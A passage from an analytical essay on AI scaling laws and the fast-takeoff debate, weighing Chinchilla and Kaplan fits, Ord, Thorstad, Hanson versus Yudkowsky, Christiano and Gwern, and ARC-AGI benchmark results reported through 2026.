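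So about 50 is a better estimate than 90 within the range DeepMind tested, but it's less certain beyond that range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes DeepMind's own data well but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions because different experiments can have different slopes. DeepMind's advice about the ratio of tokens to parameters depends less on the exact constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the best ratio hardly changes with compute as long as α and β are nearly equal.

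### Why the answers are so far apart

| Fit | What halves | Scaling exponent for compute | Compute required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Total loss | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Reducible loss | 0.154 | about 91 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Reducible loss | 0.178 | about 49 times |

The calculations in this table differ mainly in which quantity they halve. This makes returns appear to get much better between 2020 and 2022, but they didn't.

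For Chinchilla's size and training data, the refitted formula gives a total loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible and 0.16 is reducible. With 49 times the compute, the reducible part would halve to 0.08 and the total would fall to about 1.90, a reduction of 4 per cent. Kaplan's formula, the source of the million-fold figure, predicts a larger reduction at this scale, 18 per cent for the same increase in compute. If DeepMind's original constants are right, the irreducible loss is 1.69, so no amount of compute can halve a total loss that is already below 3.38.

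The two formulas can still describe much the same data. A curve with a floor looks steep while the reducible part is large and gets flatter as that part shrinks. At a total loss of about 2.5, Hoffmann's formula is about as steep as Kaplan's straight line. Over a limited range, and with some scatter in the points, a straight line does a reasonable job of imitating the curve. (The teams used different text and cut it into tokens differently, so their losses aren't strictly comparable.)

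Training programs output the total loss, but the reducible loss is better for asking how much is left to learn. Kaplan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that distance from the floor might be more meaningful, because even a small reduction in it could represent a significant improvement. However, the floor is not observed directly. It is estimated in the same fit as the exponents, and raising the estimate from 1.69 to 1.82 is a big change compared with the 0.16 of reducible loss that Chinchilla had left.

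At these exponents, the roughly 70-fold increase in training compute from each GPT model to the next about halves the reducible loss. The improvement people noticed as a new generation therefore corresponds to about one halving, although better methods also contributed to those models.

### Ord's scaling paradox

In the 2025 Forethought essay *The Scaling Paradox*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord measured accuracy as the inverse of loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. On Kaplan's numbers, compute then has to rise as the 20th power of accuracy, data as the 11th and parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of its size, but those powers rarely exceed 3 in practice. Ord concluded that the scaling laws show "poor but predictable scaling".

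Ord's 20th power depends heavily on his choice of the total loss. Inverting the reducible loss instead gives about the sixth power (5.6 with the refitted constants and 6.5 with the original ones). This is much lower but still twice the highest power usually found in tractable problems, so Ord's description of the scaling as "poor" holds under either measure.

His treatment of Chinchilla is weaker. He noticed that DeepMind's best losses form a slightly curved line on a chart with logarithmic axes, and took this as evidence that scaling is even worse than a power law. But an irreducible loss would be enough to bend the line this way, even if the reducible loss followed a perfect power law. Approaching the irreducible loss always takes enormous resources, even for an ideal learner. Hoffmann and colleagues did report that projections from very small models differ from projections from larger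 ones, and left the cause for future work, so some further slowing may also contribute to the curve.

Ord argues that many AI researchers were still impressed because there was plenty of room to spend more. A developer in 2020 could foresee a training run thousands of times larger than any before it that a big company could still afford, and that might be worth the money if the result could do a large share of human work. The word "predictable" in Ord's phrase matters as much as "poor", because a company is more willing to pay for a huge run if it can use small runs to estimate the loss in advance.

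He also thought that a more efficient way to learn must exist, because people reach general intelligence without reading the whole internet. Its discovery could bring a sudden jump in capability if developers then ran it in data centres built for the inefficient method. This possibility weakens the argument that small exponents rule out a fast takeoff. However, the Baidu team tried several designs without finding one that changed an exponent, and it's hard to say how likely such a discovery is.

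### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

The scaling laws discussed so far concern pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning and at run time. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kind of output that led to correct answers more likely. At run time, the finished model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

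Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares reinforcement learning compute with run-time compute, using OpenAI's charts of o1's accuracy on competition mathematics, which cover a hundredfold range of each. A hundred times as much run-time compute raised accuracy from roughly 20 per cent to 80 per cent, but a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 per cent to 66 per cent. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so at that rate it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from a hundred times as much run-time compute. A chart for the later o3 model agrees fairly well, showing accuracy rising from about 26 per cent to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

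He then estimated how much more compute reinforcement learning would need to produce an improvement on the scale of a new GPT generation, which he equated with a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. Two earlier estimates, one of them from board games, suggest that this is equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in compute at run time. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as run-time compute, so a comparable improvement would take a millionfold increase. That figure depends on two rough conversions, and the board-game estimate used in the first may not apply to language models.

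Scaling up reinforcement learning was still inexpensive for what it gained, because it started so small. A tenfold increase from 1 per cent of the pre-training budget to 10 per cent raises the total cost of training by only about a tenth. Once the two budgets are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. In November 2025 Ord judged that leading developers were near this point. He expected 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning to bring another jump or two in reasoning ability, after which further gains from it would no longer be inexpensive.

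Run-time compute adds to the cost of every use of a model, whereas developers pay for training only once. Ord compared one of Anthropic's early reasoning models with the ordinary model it probably came from, and found that most of the improvement depended on chains of reasoning about 30 times as long.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the figure of 10,000. It objects that the figure relies on slopes read off a few points on charts with missing labels, and that OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of total costs. The objection about labels is only partly fair, since Ord found a version of the o1 charts that marks the relative amounts of compute. Its argument about methods is stronger, because it cites experiments in which a better recipe more than doubled the slope. The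 paper also argues that the burden of inference costs is temporary, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability seems to fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year.

Those experiments are the most systematic published study of the subject. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics problems. They tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. A power law fitted the results less reliably than an S-shaped curve:

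R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of compute, R₀ is the share at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness.

If B is 1, the model has made 9 per cent of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50 per cent at C_mid, 91 per cent at ten times C_mid and 99 per cent at a hundred times. The gain from each tenfold increase in compute grows at first and shrinks later. The middle of the curve is close to straight when compute is on a logarithmic axis, which is the pattern in OpenAI's charts. Far to the right, the gap below the ceiling shrinks as a power law with exponent B, so it behaves like the reducible loss in pre-training, which is the gap above a floor.

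The ceiling is weaker evidence for Walsh than it first appears, because it belongs to a particular recipe, model and set of problems. The best recipe in the study had a fitted ceiling of 0.61, so even unlimited training of that model on those problems would leave 39 per cent of attempts failing. But doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely had raised the ceiling to that level from 0.52, and a larger model had a higher ceiling still. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), that larger model matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Fairly modest changes were enough to raise the ceiling, which isn't the behaviour Walsh described.

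Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and its forecast for the second half was close to the actual results. Less stable recipes were harder to predict. Some recipes that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings and fell behind with more.

As with Walsh's series, the early part of the curve doesn't show whether performance is heading for a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a plain logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling, and found that both fitted extremely well over the range of the data. The plateau usually shows up only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning.

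### On the curve or below it

In late 2024, news reports claimed that scaling had hit a wall, because leading developers' largest new models were improving less than the developers had hoped. Much of the argument that followed mixed two senses of "diminishing returns". It had been public knowledge since 2020 that returns shrink along the known curve, so only results worse than the curve predicts, which is the sense used in the note on Gwern.net, would have been news.

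A model can disappoint people and still perform exactly as the scaling law predicts. With the exponents above, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. Starting from Chinchilla, that lowers the total loss from 1.97 to about 1.92, a difference of less than 3 per cent. A tenfold increase in compute is also only about half a GPT generation on a logarithmic scale, so anyone who expected it to produce another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was bound to be disappointed.

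Models do sometimes perform worse than they would have with better training choices. According to the refitted formula, a model with a better balance of parameters and data could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. At Baidu, language models fell short of the power law on the largest data sets, which led Hestness and colleagues to check their settings. Using larger batches of text and making bigger adjustments to the model at each training step usually closed much of the gap. So even a real shortfall may come from a fixable mistake, and it takes more experiments to find out.

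A shortage of text would be harder to fix. If D stops growing, the B term stops shrinking, however large the model gets. At Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, that term makes up nearly half of the reducible loss. A developer who ran out of new text there and kept enlarging the model would see gains fade while the loss was still well above its irreducible level. This is the most plausible way for pre-training to stall while still following the scaling laws.

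The 2024 reports described disappointing performance but didn't compare a measured loss with a forecast from smaller runs using the same recipe. To show that models had fallen short of the scaling laws, the measured loss would have had to be clearly worse than the forecast. The reports are decent evidence that the next step in scale brought little improvement for the resources it used, as critics of fast takeoff would expect and the scaling laws already implied. They aren't good evidence that the laws had stopped holding, but they don't rule that out, since developers don't publish most of the relevant losses.

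## The case that scaling results support the critics

The case for the critics of fast takeoff is that, throughout the history of deep learning, steady gains required exponentially growing inputs, and capability rose with the spending of large firms, without any small project leaping ahead. The disappointing models of late 2024 fit this case, because developers had spent far more for a modest improvement. Each defender makes only part of this argument. Felten and Chollet argued about how gains relate to inputs, but neither had measurements of language models. The economist Robin Hanson argued about who would make the progress, and he expected explosive growth in the end.

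### Exponential computing, linear gains

The 5,000-fold increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was enough to halve the reducible loss only about twice. On the critics' reading, progress looked steady only because spending grew so fast. An AI that had to produce the next halving on a fixed stock of chips would need to find a roughly seventyfold gain in better methods alone. If efficiency triples each year and physical compute quadruples, as Epoch AI estimated, effective compute grows seventyfold in under two years. Better methods alone would take nearly four. (This assumes that research continues at its recent pace, which is exactly what believers in a fast takeoff deny.)

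Felten's evidence for this pattern came from chess. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for it in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They collected data on how much computing power each system used and how well it performed, then fitted both a logarithmic curve and a power law to the data.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained by the logarithmic curve | Variation explained by the power law |
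|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 80% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 63% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error falls by 0.33 °F | 94% | 92% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 88% |
| Oil drilling at BP | success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% | 78% |

The gains in the table are what Felten would have predicted. At that rate, reducing the error of a three-day forecast by one more degree requires a thousand times the computing power. The US weather service cut this error from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, but its computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

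Some of these results are weaker than others. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable computing figures for only five systems. For oil, they meant to study four companies but kept only BP, because two had too few data points and another had records they didn't trust. BP's figure also leaves out a strong downward trend that arises because companies drill the easy wells first.

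A more general problem is that computing power and methods improved over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to computing in the fitted curves may have come from better programs. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers in these fields routinely run experiments showing that extra computing helps. The question, however, is how much it helps. In chess the error is probably modest. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, expected about 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed, not far below the fitted 242.

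But chess also shows how much people can gain without more hardware. Deep Blue used 480 specialised processors. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single desktop computer from 1994. The returns to computing were as poor as Felten said, but any comparison between chess and self-improving AI also has to include the gains from better methods, because an AI doing research would work on those methods.

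### Thorstad's argument from sublinear growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses the results from these five fields as a premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues against the strong claim that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In the version he takes from Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad points out that such curves have misled people before. In a famous 1960 model, also hyperbolic, world population became infinite by 2026.

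His argument from computing is that processing speed, memory and similar capacities have grown exponentially for decades, while performance on tasks that seem to require intelligence has grown linearly at best. He concludes that intelligence grows sublinearly in these capacities, meaning less than in proportion to them. Exponential growth in intelligence would therefore require the capacities to grow faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth would require them to grow even faster. As a check, he notes that the number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period.

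The step from "sublinear" to "faster than exponential" is a mistake. A square-root law is sublinear too, yet under any power law ordinary exponential growth in capacity produces exponential growth in intelligence. Thorstad's conclusion needs a relation as flat as a logarithm. The table above gives little reason to prefer one, because the power law explains about as much of the variation as the logarithmic curve, and more of it in Go. (The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the power law was fitted to the logarithm of performance.)

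A weaker version of Thorstad's conclusion is still right. If computing power keeps growing at familiar rates and nothing else changes, the power laws for chess and Go don't lead to a takeoff. Their exponent is about 0.05. The computing power behind Go programs grew by 95 per cent a year, which at that exponent raises a program's rating by about 3.4 per cent a year and doubles it in about 21 years. That growth is exponential, but too slow to be called an explosion.

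Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and says that nobody has. The challenge is fair, but the five measures in the table can't show that nothing meets it, because none of them could have met it. Protein-folding scores and drilling success rates stop at 100 per cent, and a forecast error can't fall below zero. Elo ratings have no maximum, but they are logarithmic by construction. An extra 242 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about four, so the chess programs that improved linearly in Elo improved exponentially in odds.

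Thorstad writes in a footnote that scaling laws are power laws and so fall short of hyperbolic growth. But a scaling law doesn't include time, so it can't be called faster or slower than a growth curve. His stronger point is that, under scaling laws, a shortage of one input, such as text, can limit the gains from the others.

The largest gap in the argument concerns feedback. People supplied the hardware in all five fields, and a better chess program did nothing to improve the next one. For cases with feedback, Thorstad argues separately that good ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking, and that even a slow decline in research productivity adds up over many rounds of improvement. But the AI workforce also grows over those rounds, and in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* progress accelerates if the added labour outweighs the added difficulty. Ord also finds that growth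 towards a vertical asymptote is harder to achieve than recent models suggest. This supports Thorstad against the most extreme form of the hypothesis, but a takeoff could be very fast without such an asymptote.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The critics' argument about who makes the progress goes back to a dispute that predates deep learning's successes. Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating in blog posts in 2008, met in person in 2011, and kept writing about it until 2013. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", meaning that a single system would improve itself from modest ability to overwhelming superiority within weeks or even hours. This system might be "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team with the right insights. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had sought money in 2006 to build its own self-improving AI.

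Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would make the economy grow far faster, but he objected that no single project could do it. He expected many firms to improve their systems together, each buying and copying from the others, as had happened with earlier technologies. So he isn't a diminishing-returns critic like Naam or Walsh, though he shares Chollet's view that AI progress depends on a whole civilisation.

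A 2023 retrospective reviewed some 700 pages of this material for predictions that events had since tested. It scored each prediction by which man's readers would have been more surprised by the following 15 years. The table lists five of the disagreements.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives progress? | Cheaper hardware lets people run old methods harder | Better algorithms; a 2008 desktop could probably run a human-level mind | Leading systems used vastly more compute: favours Hanson |
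| Do AI systems converge on shared designs? | Yes, as most technologies do | No, so improvements stay with the system that made them | Most of the field adopted transformers: favours Hanson |
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, promising? | Yes | It has almost no chance | Language models left it far behind: favours Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or scanned human brains running on computers? | Scanned brains, by a small margin | AI | AI advanced much faster: favours Yudkowsky |
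| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Yes, a great deal of it | A good enough design can rediscover it | AlphaGo Zero did without it, but language models depend on it: mixed |

Overall, Hanson came out slightly ahead, mostly because of the question about compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition program usually credited with starting the deep-learning boom in 2012, illustrates his point. Its main components already existed, but its designers ran them on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in about a week. Over the next eight years, the compute used in leading training runs doubled about every six months.

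AlexNet also fits poorly with the view that small projects don't leap ahead. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, nearly 11 percentage points below the runner-up's in the same competition. But it didn't stay ahead. Other researchers copied the approach, as Hanson expected, and the program played no part in designing its successors.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that a lead might not last because of diminishing returns. In its model, the benefit of extra compute shrinks so much that even a company whose budget grows exponentially faster than everyone else's eventually has little advantage in capability. If this is right, big spenders reach each level of capability first, and cheaper models reach it later. This is the closest link between scaling laws and Hanson's position, but the model covers only systems trained to predict text from a fixed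 source. It does not cover a company that keeps a better method secret or an AI that invents one.

Several people objected to the scoring. Some argued that researchers had been short of ideas more than compute. They said that researchers in 2008 could have made rapid progress with the 2017 paper that introduced transformers by assembling chips they already had, but would still have faced years of work if given modern chips without the paper. Others pointed out that a finished language model can run on a laptop, which is a little closer to Yudkowsky's desktop than the cost of training suggests. The reply was that laptop models are much weaker than the best ones and can't be trained on the laptop. People also disagreed about how much AI systems share. Developers have adopted one another's designs, but they mostly train each new model from scratch, so systems seldom pass what they have learned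 directly to one another.

Training leading AI systems now takes far more computing than Yudkowsky thought necessary for a mind, and I find that hard to explain away. Nobody can run the thought experiment about 2008, and it doesn't change how much computing these systems required.

Yudkowsky claims that he was closer to the truth than Hanson. He says that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own view was, because simple designs generalised across many subjects and improved quickly with more compute. He has a reasonable point about Hanson, whose enthusiasm for Cyc suggests that he would not have expected one simple network to learn so many skills from text. It's less clear that Yudkowsky predicted this himself. In the debate he said that a system with human-level skill at something like biology research would have to be general, and that a few deep insights separated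 existing programs from such a system. He did not predict in either statement that the system would be simple, or that so much of the improvement would come from scale.

He also conceded that he had expected rapid gains in capability to need self-improvement or something similar, but it "turned out that capabilities started scaling a whole lot without self-improvement". This helps the critics, because the rapid progress of recent years can't serve as an example of the feedback he predicted. But if no system has yet done most of the work of improving itself, the fact that no project has leapt ahead is only weak evidence of what would happen once a system could.

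### Smooth is not slow

Paul Christiano was the leading defender of gradual progress after 2018, and his position shows that smooth curves offer little reassurance. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for a continuous acceleration spread across many participants rather than a breakthrough within a small group. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected someone to build a slightly worse version of any transformative AI first, and expected that version to have already transformed much of the world before the better one arrived.

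The scaling record fits this picture well. Loss falls along a smooth curve, the results of small training runs predict those of large ones, and each generation of models has had less capable predecessors that people found useful. Yudkowsky preferred examples such as the first atomic bomb, which had no slightly weaker version a year earlier. He also cited human evolution, in which brains only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's brought science and technology. Christiano replied that evolution hadn't selected chimpanzees for technology, so it had left easy improvements unmade. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would be unlikely to overlook such improvements for long.

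But Christiano's "slow takeoff" was slow only compared with a fast one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the two men's later debate, gives his test for it, which is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the time, output was doubling about every 25 years, or growing roughly 2.8 per cent a year. Doubling in four years means growing 19 per cent a year, faster than any large economy has sustained for long, and Christiano expected this to be the slower phase before annual doublings. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

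Smooth progress can also feel sudden to the people living through it. The same essay describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Slow regulators could make the change look even more abrupt in economic statistics by keeping earlier systems off the market while research continued.

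*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people often misread "slow" as a claim about timing, when Christiano was describing the shape of the curve. A smooth takeoff could still be over within months. It might even arrive sooner, since moderately capable AI would be contributing to the economy and to research before the most capable systems existed.

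Smooth scaling is limited evidence in Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky, and weaker evidence still in the critics' dispute with either of them. In 2021 Christiano offered to bet on almost any near-term trend in AI, because he thought Yudkowsky expected too many sudden breaks. Yudkowsky replied that both of them would extrapolate straight lines in the near term, and described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". Years of smooth scaling count somewhat against his tendency to expect sudden jumps, but they are also what he said he expected to see before any sharp break. Christiano expected self-improvement to be gradual too, with AIs that were mediocre at research arriving before excellent ones, but he still thought it would lead to runaway growth.

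## The case that scaling results count against the critics

Smooth progress that requires large increases in compute supports the critics only if it stalls or leaves AI systems weak, and the opposing case is that neither has happened. Returns in deep learning turned out to be much worse than the square law that worried Naam, since compute has to rise as roughly the sixth power of the improvement in reducible loss. Yet within a few years AI systems went from failing puzzles that ordinary people find easy to solving nearly all of them.

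### No plateau over the measured range

Walsh's suggestion that learning algorithms "top out" was the easiest of the critics' claims to check. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off as compute grew about a hundred-million-fold. OpenAI soon scaled further with GPT-3, announced in 2020, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2.

Even Gwern Branwen, the independent writer behind Gwern.net, who took scaling seriously, had expected trouble. After looking at other large models of the time, he thought that the curves were starting to bend and that it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters. In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he reported that GPT-3 had passed that size and its loss was still falling about as fast as OpenAI's formula predicted.

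Walsh was right that individual models reach a limit, as Baidu's speech experiments showed, but that limit does not apply to the method as a whole. The scaling curve could still flatten over the next factor of ten, particularly if developers run short of text, but it has held over many factors of ten, so the evidence so far is against him.

### Why costly gains need not mean weak systems

Many of the critics' readers, and sometimes the critics themselves, went from "each gain costs more than the last" to "AI will never be much more capable than people". Gwern breaks this inference into steps in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, using Naam's essay as his main example:

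1. Most of the problems that an intelligent agent needs to solve get much harder as they get larger.
2. Any agent can therefore solve them only at small sizes.
3. The best agent can handle only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

According to this argument, if each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference too. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued similarly that computers will never solve some mathematical problems, so people who work on them need never fear for their jobs. Gwern points out that chess and Go are hard in this sense, yet computers beat everyone at both.

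The first step relies on proofs about exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. A standard hard problem is finding the shortest route through a set of cities. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. Gwern concedes that removing the last fraction of a per cent can take an enormous amount of computing, so this reply works only where a nearly perfect answer is good enough.

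The third step leaves out constant factors, such as how long each operation takes. Complexity theory describes only how the work grows with the size of the problem. Two agents facing the same growth curve can work at very different speeds, because specialised chips and careful programming can make a calculation run orders of magnitude faster. An agent can also acquire more computers.

How much extra computing power helps depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. A thousand times the computing power handles a problem 32 times as large if the work rises as the square of the size, and 10 times as large if it rises as the cube. If each added unit of size doubles the work, the same increase adds only 10 units. Gwern's reply is therefore strong against Naam's square law but weak against exponential difficulty, which Naam also considered quite likely. Deep learning's measured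 returns fall between these two cases. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a thousandfold increase in computing power removes about 71 per cent of the reducible loss.

Gwern's objection to the fourth step matters most, because it concerns the practical value of a gain, which scaling laws do not measure. He compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882, with Komodo, a leading chess program rated 3358 in 2016. The 476-point gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game. If no games are drawn, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. By Thompson and colleagues' estimate, gaining 476 points requires nearly a hundredfold increase in computing power. Although the rating gain is small for that much computing power, it turns an even match into a near-certain win.

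Most of Gwern's examples, such as horse races, investing and shipping companies with thin profit margins, are contests in which a small advantage can win the whole prize. Research is different, because a slightly better chemist doesn't make all the discoveries that a slightly worse one would have made. So the examples are good reasons to think that costly improvements could make AI powerful in an economy or a war, but they are much weaker evidence that the improvements would speed up AI research, which a takeoff requires.

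Gwern disputes the fifth step, arguing that small advantages compound over many decisions. He also questions the conclusion, since people could copy a human-level AI onto as many computers as they had. Millions of such copies could transform society even if none was smarter than a person.

Gwern's evidence from biology is more mixed. A human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's 760 million, and each additional neuron presumably contributed less than the one before. Humans nevertheless took over the planet. But elephants, with 267 billion neurons, did not. Gwern attributes this to the demands of a huge body, which may be right, but people also rely on knowledge accumulated over thousands of years, as Chollet stressed. The comparison shows that diminishing returns are compatible with enormous power, but not how much of that power came from the extra neurons.

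### The same curves as a budget

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern used OpenAI's curves to ask what further improvement would cost and who could pay for it. GPT-3 had cost around $5 million to train, a lot for a research project but very little for a large company. He estimated that a model with trillions of parameters would cost between $10 million and $100 million even without a better method. A critic would also be right to see a terrible rate of return in the same curves, but the rate of return alone doesn't determine whether anyone can afford the next model.

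He also had a reason to expect small reductions in loss to matter. Early in training, a language model learns letter frequencies and spelling, which greatly reduces its loss but teaches it almost nothing about the world. Later improvements are smaller and harder to make. In Gwern's 73-character example, the words "Janelle ate some ice cream, because" are followed by "she". A model that hasn't learned that Janelle is probably a woman gives equal probability to "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss, the information in a coin toss. Averaged over the sentence, this is about 0.014 bits per character. The effect on the loss is tiny, but any reader would notice the mistake. Errors of logic or cause and effect, such as ice cream that melts in a freezer, are rarer still and affect the loss even less.

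If this is right, the last reductions in loss are the most expensive and the most valuable, and a curve of loss against compute understates what developers get for their money. Gwern admitted that the argument had not fully convinced him before GPT-3, because a model might need more text than exists, or might go on memorising facts without learning to reason.

He mistakenly wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural ones. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the reduction was about a quarter. This correction helps his case. He projected that a thousandfold increase in compute would cut the loss by almost another 30 per cent, to 1.24, which would then be at least as big a step as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The projection is shaky, though, because it leaves out the irreducible loss and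 goes well past the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down.

Gwern asked what capabilities a lower loss would bring, answered "I don't know", and added that he knew of nobody who did. He also thought that GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, and so misjudged other developers. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, he recalled that many people had at first dismissed GPT-3 as a colossal waste because it was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 but scored only moderately better. They had inferred that the system was weak, but the larger models that followed soon made that judgement look mistaken.

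### Chollet's puzzles

GPT-3's scores on standard tests hadn't shown what was new about it, and Gwern suggested in 2020 that something like Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) might do better. Chollet designed ARC to test how well a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, now runs three versions of the test.

In the first version, a system is given before-and-after pairs of small grids of coloured cells, usually two to six pairs per puzzle. It has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. The second version has harder puzzles in the same format. Between 2 and 10 members of the public attempted each one, and ARC Prize kept only puzzles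 that at least two of them solved. People can therefore solve every puzzle, but a typical person would score less than 100 per cent.

In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced the third version, a set of simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public provided the human baseline, which is the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level.

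| Version | Human baseline | AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97% and 98% for two testers | 98.5% in OpenAI's own table (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved every puzzle | 3.0% (May 2025); 54% (late 2025); 95.0% in OpenAI's own table (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People can solve every game | 0.5% (March 2026); 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test software (September 2026) |

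In 16 months, AI systems went from solving almost none of the tasks on ARC-AGI-2 to solving almost all of them. The latest scores are from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

Felten's linear progress is enough to produce a jump like this. Suppose each puzzle is an opponent with an Elo rating. A score of 3 per cent means odds of about 1 to 32, and 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1. The difference is about 1,100 Elo points, or 70 points a month. At a steady 70 points a month, the score in late 2025 would have been about 34 per cent, close to the 37.6 per cent that ARC Prize gave the best commercial model at the time. Three scores from different systems can't establish a trend, and real puzzles vary in difficulty. But the example shows that progress can be linear on the critics' preferred scale and still take a system from useless to excellent in little more than a year.

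Gwern had suggested that such a change surprises people because human abilities occupy a narrow band and people judge everything below it as uniformly bad. They don't notice a system improving until it enters the band, and a little more steady progress then takes it past the top.

The two headline ARC-AGI-3 scores need more careful reading because they come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface and keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

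Many reports compared the 99.9 per cent with a score of 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the older score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent, which is still a large rise.

The harness made a big difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tripling GPT-5.6 Sol's score by letting the model keep its reasoning and condense its history. Astra with its reasoning effort set to none scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter, well above its best score with the Standard harness, and at a lower cost of about $19,000 against $26,000. A large gain at lower cost counts against the view that every improvement requires exponentially more computing, but also against crediting the whole gain to scaling.

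With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had thought that even an AI that solved the games might need far more trial and error than a person.

### The critics' reply

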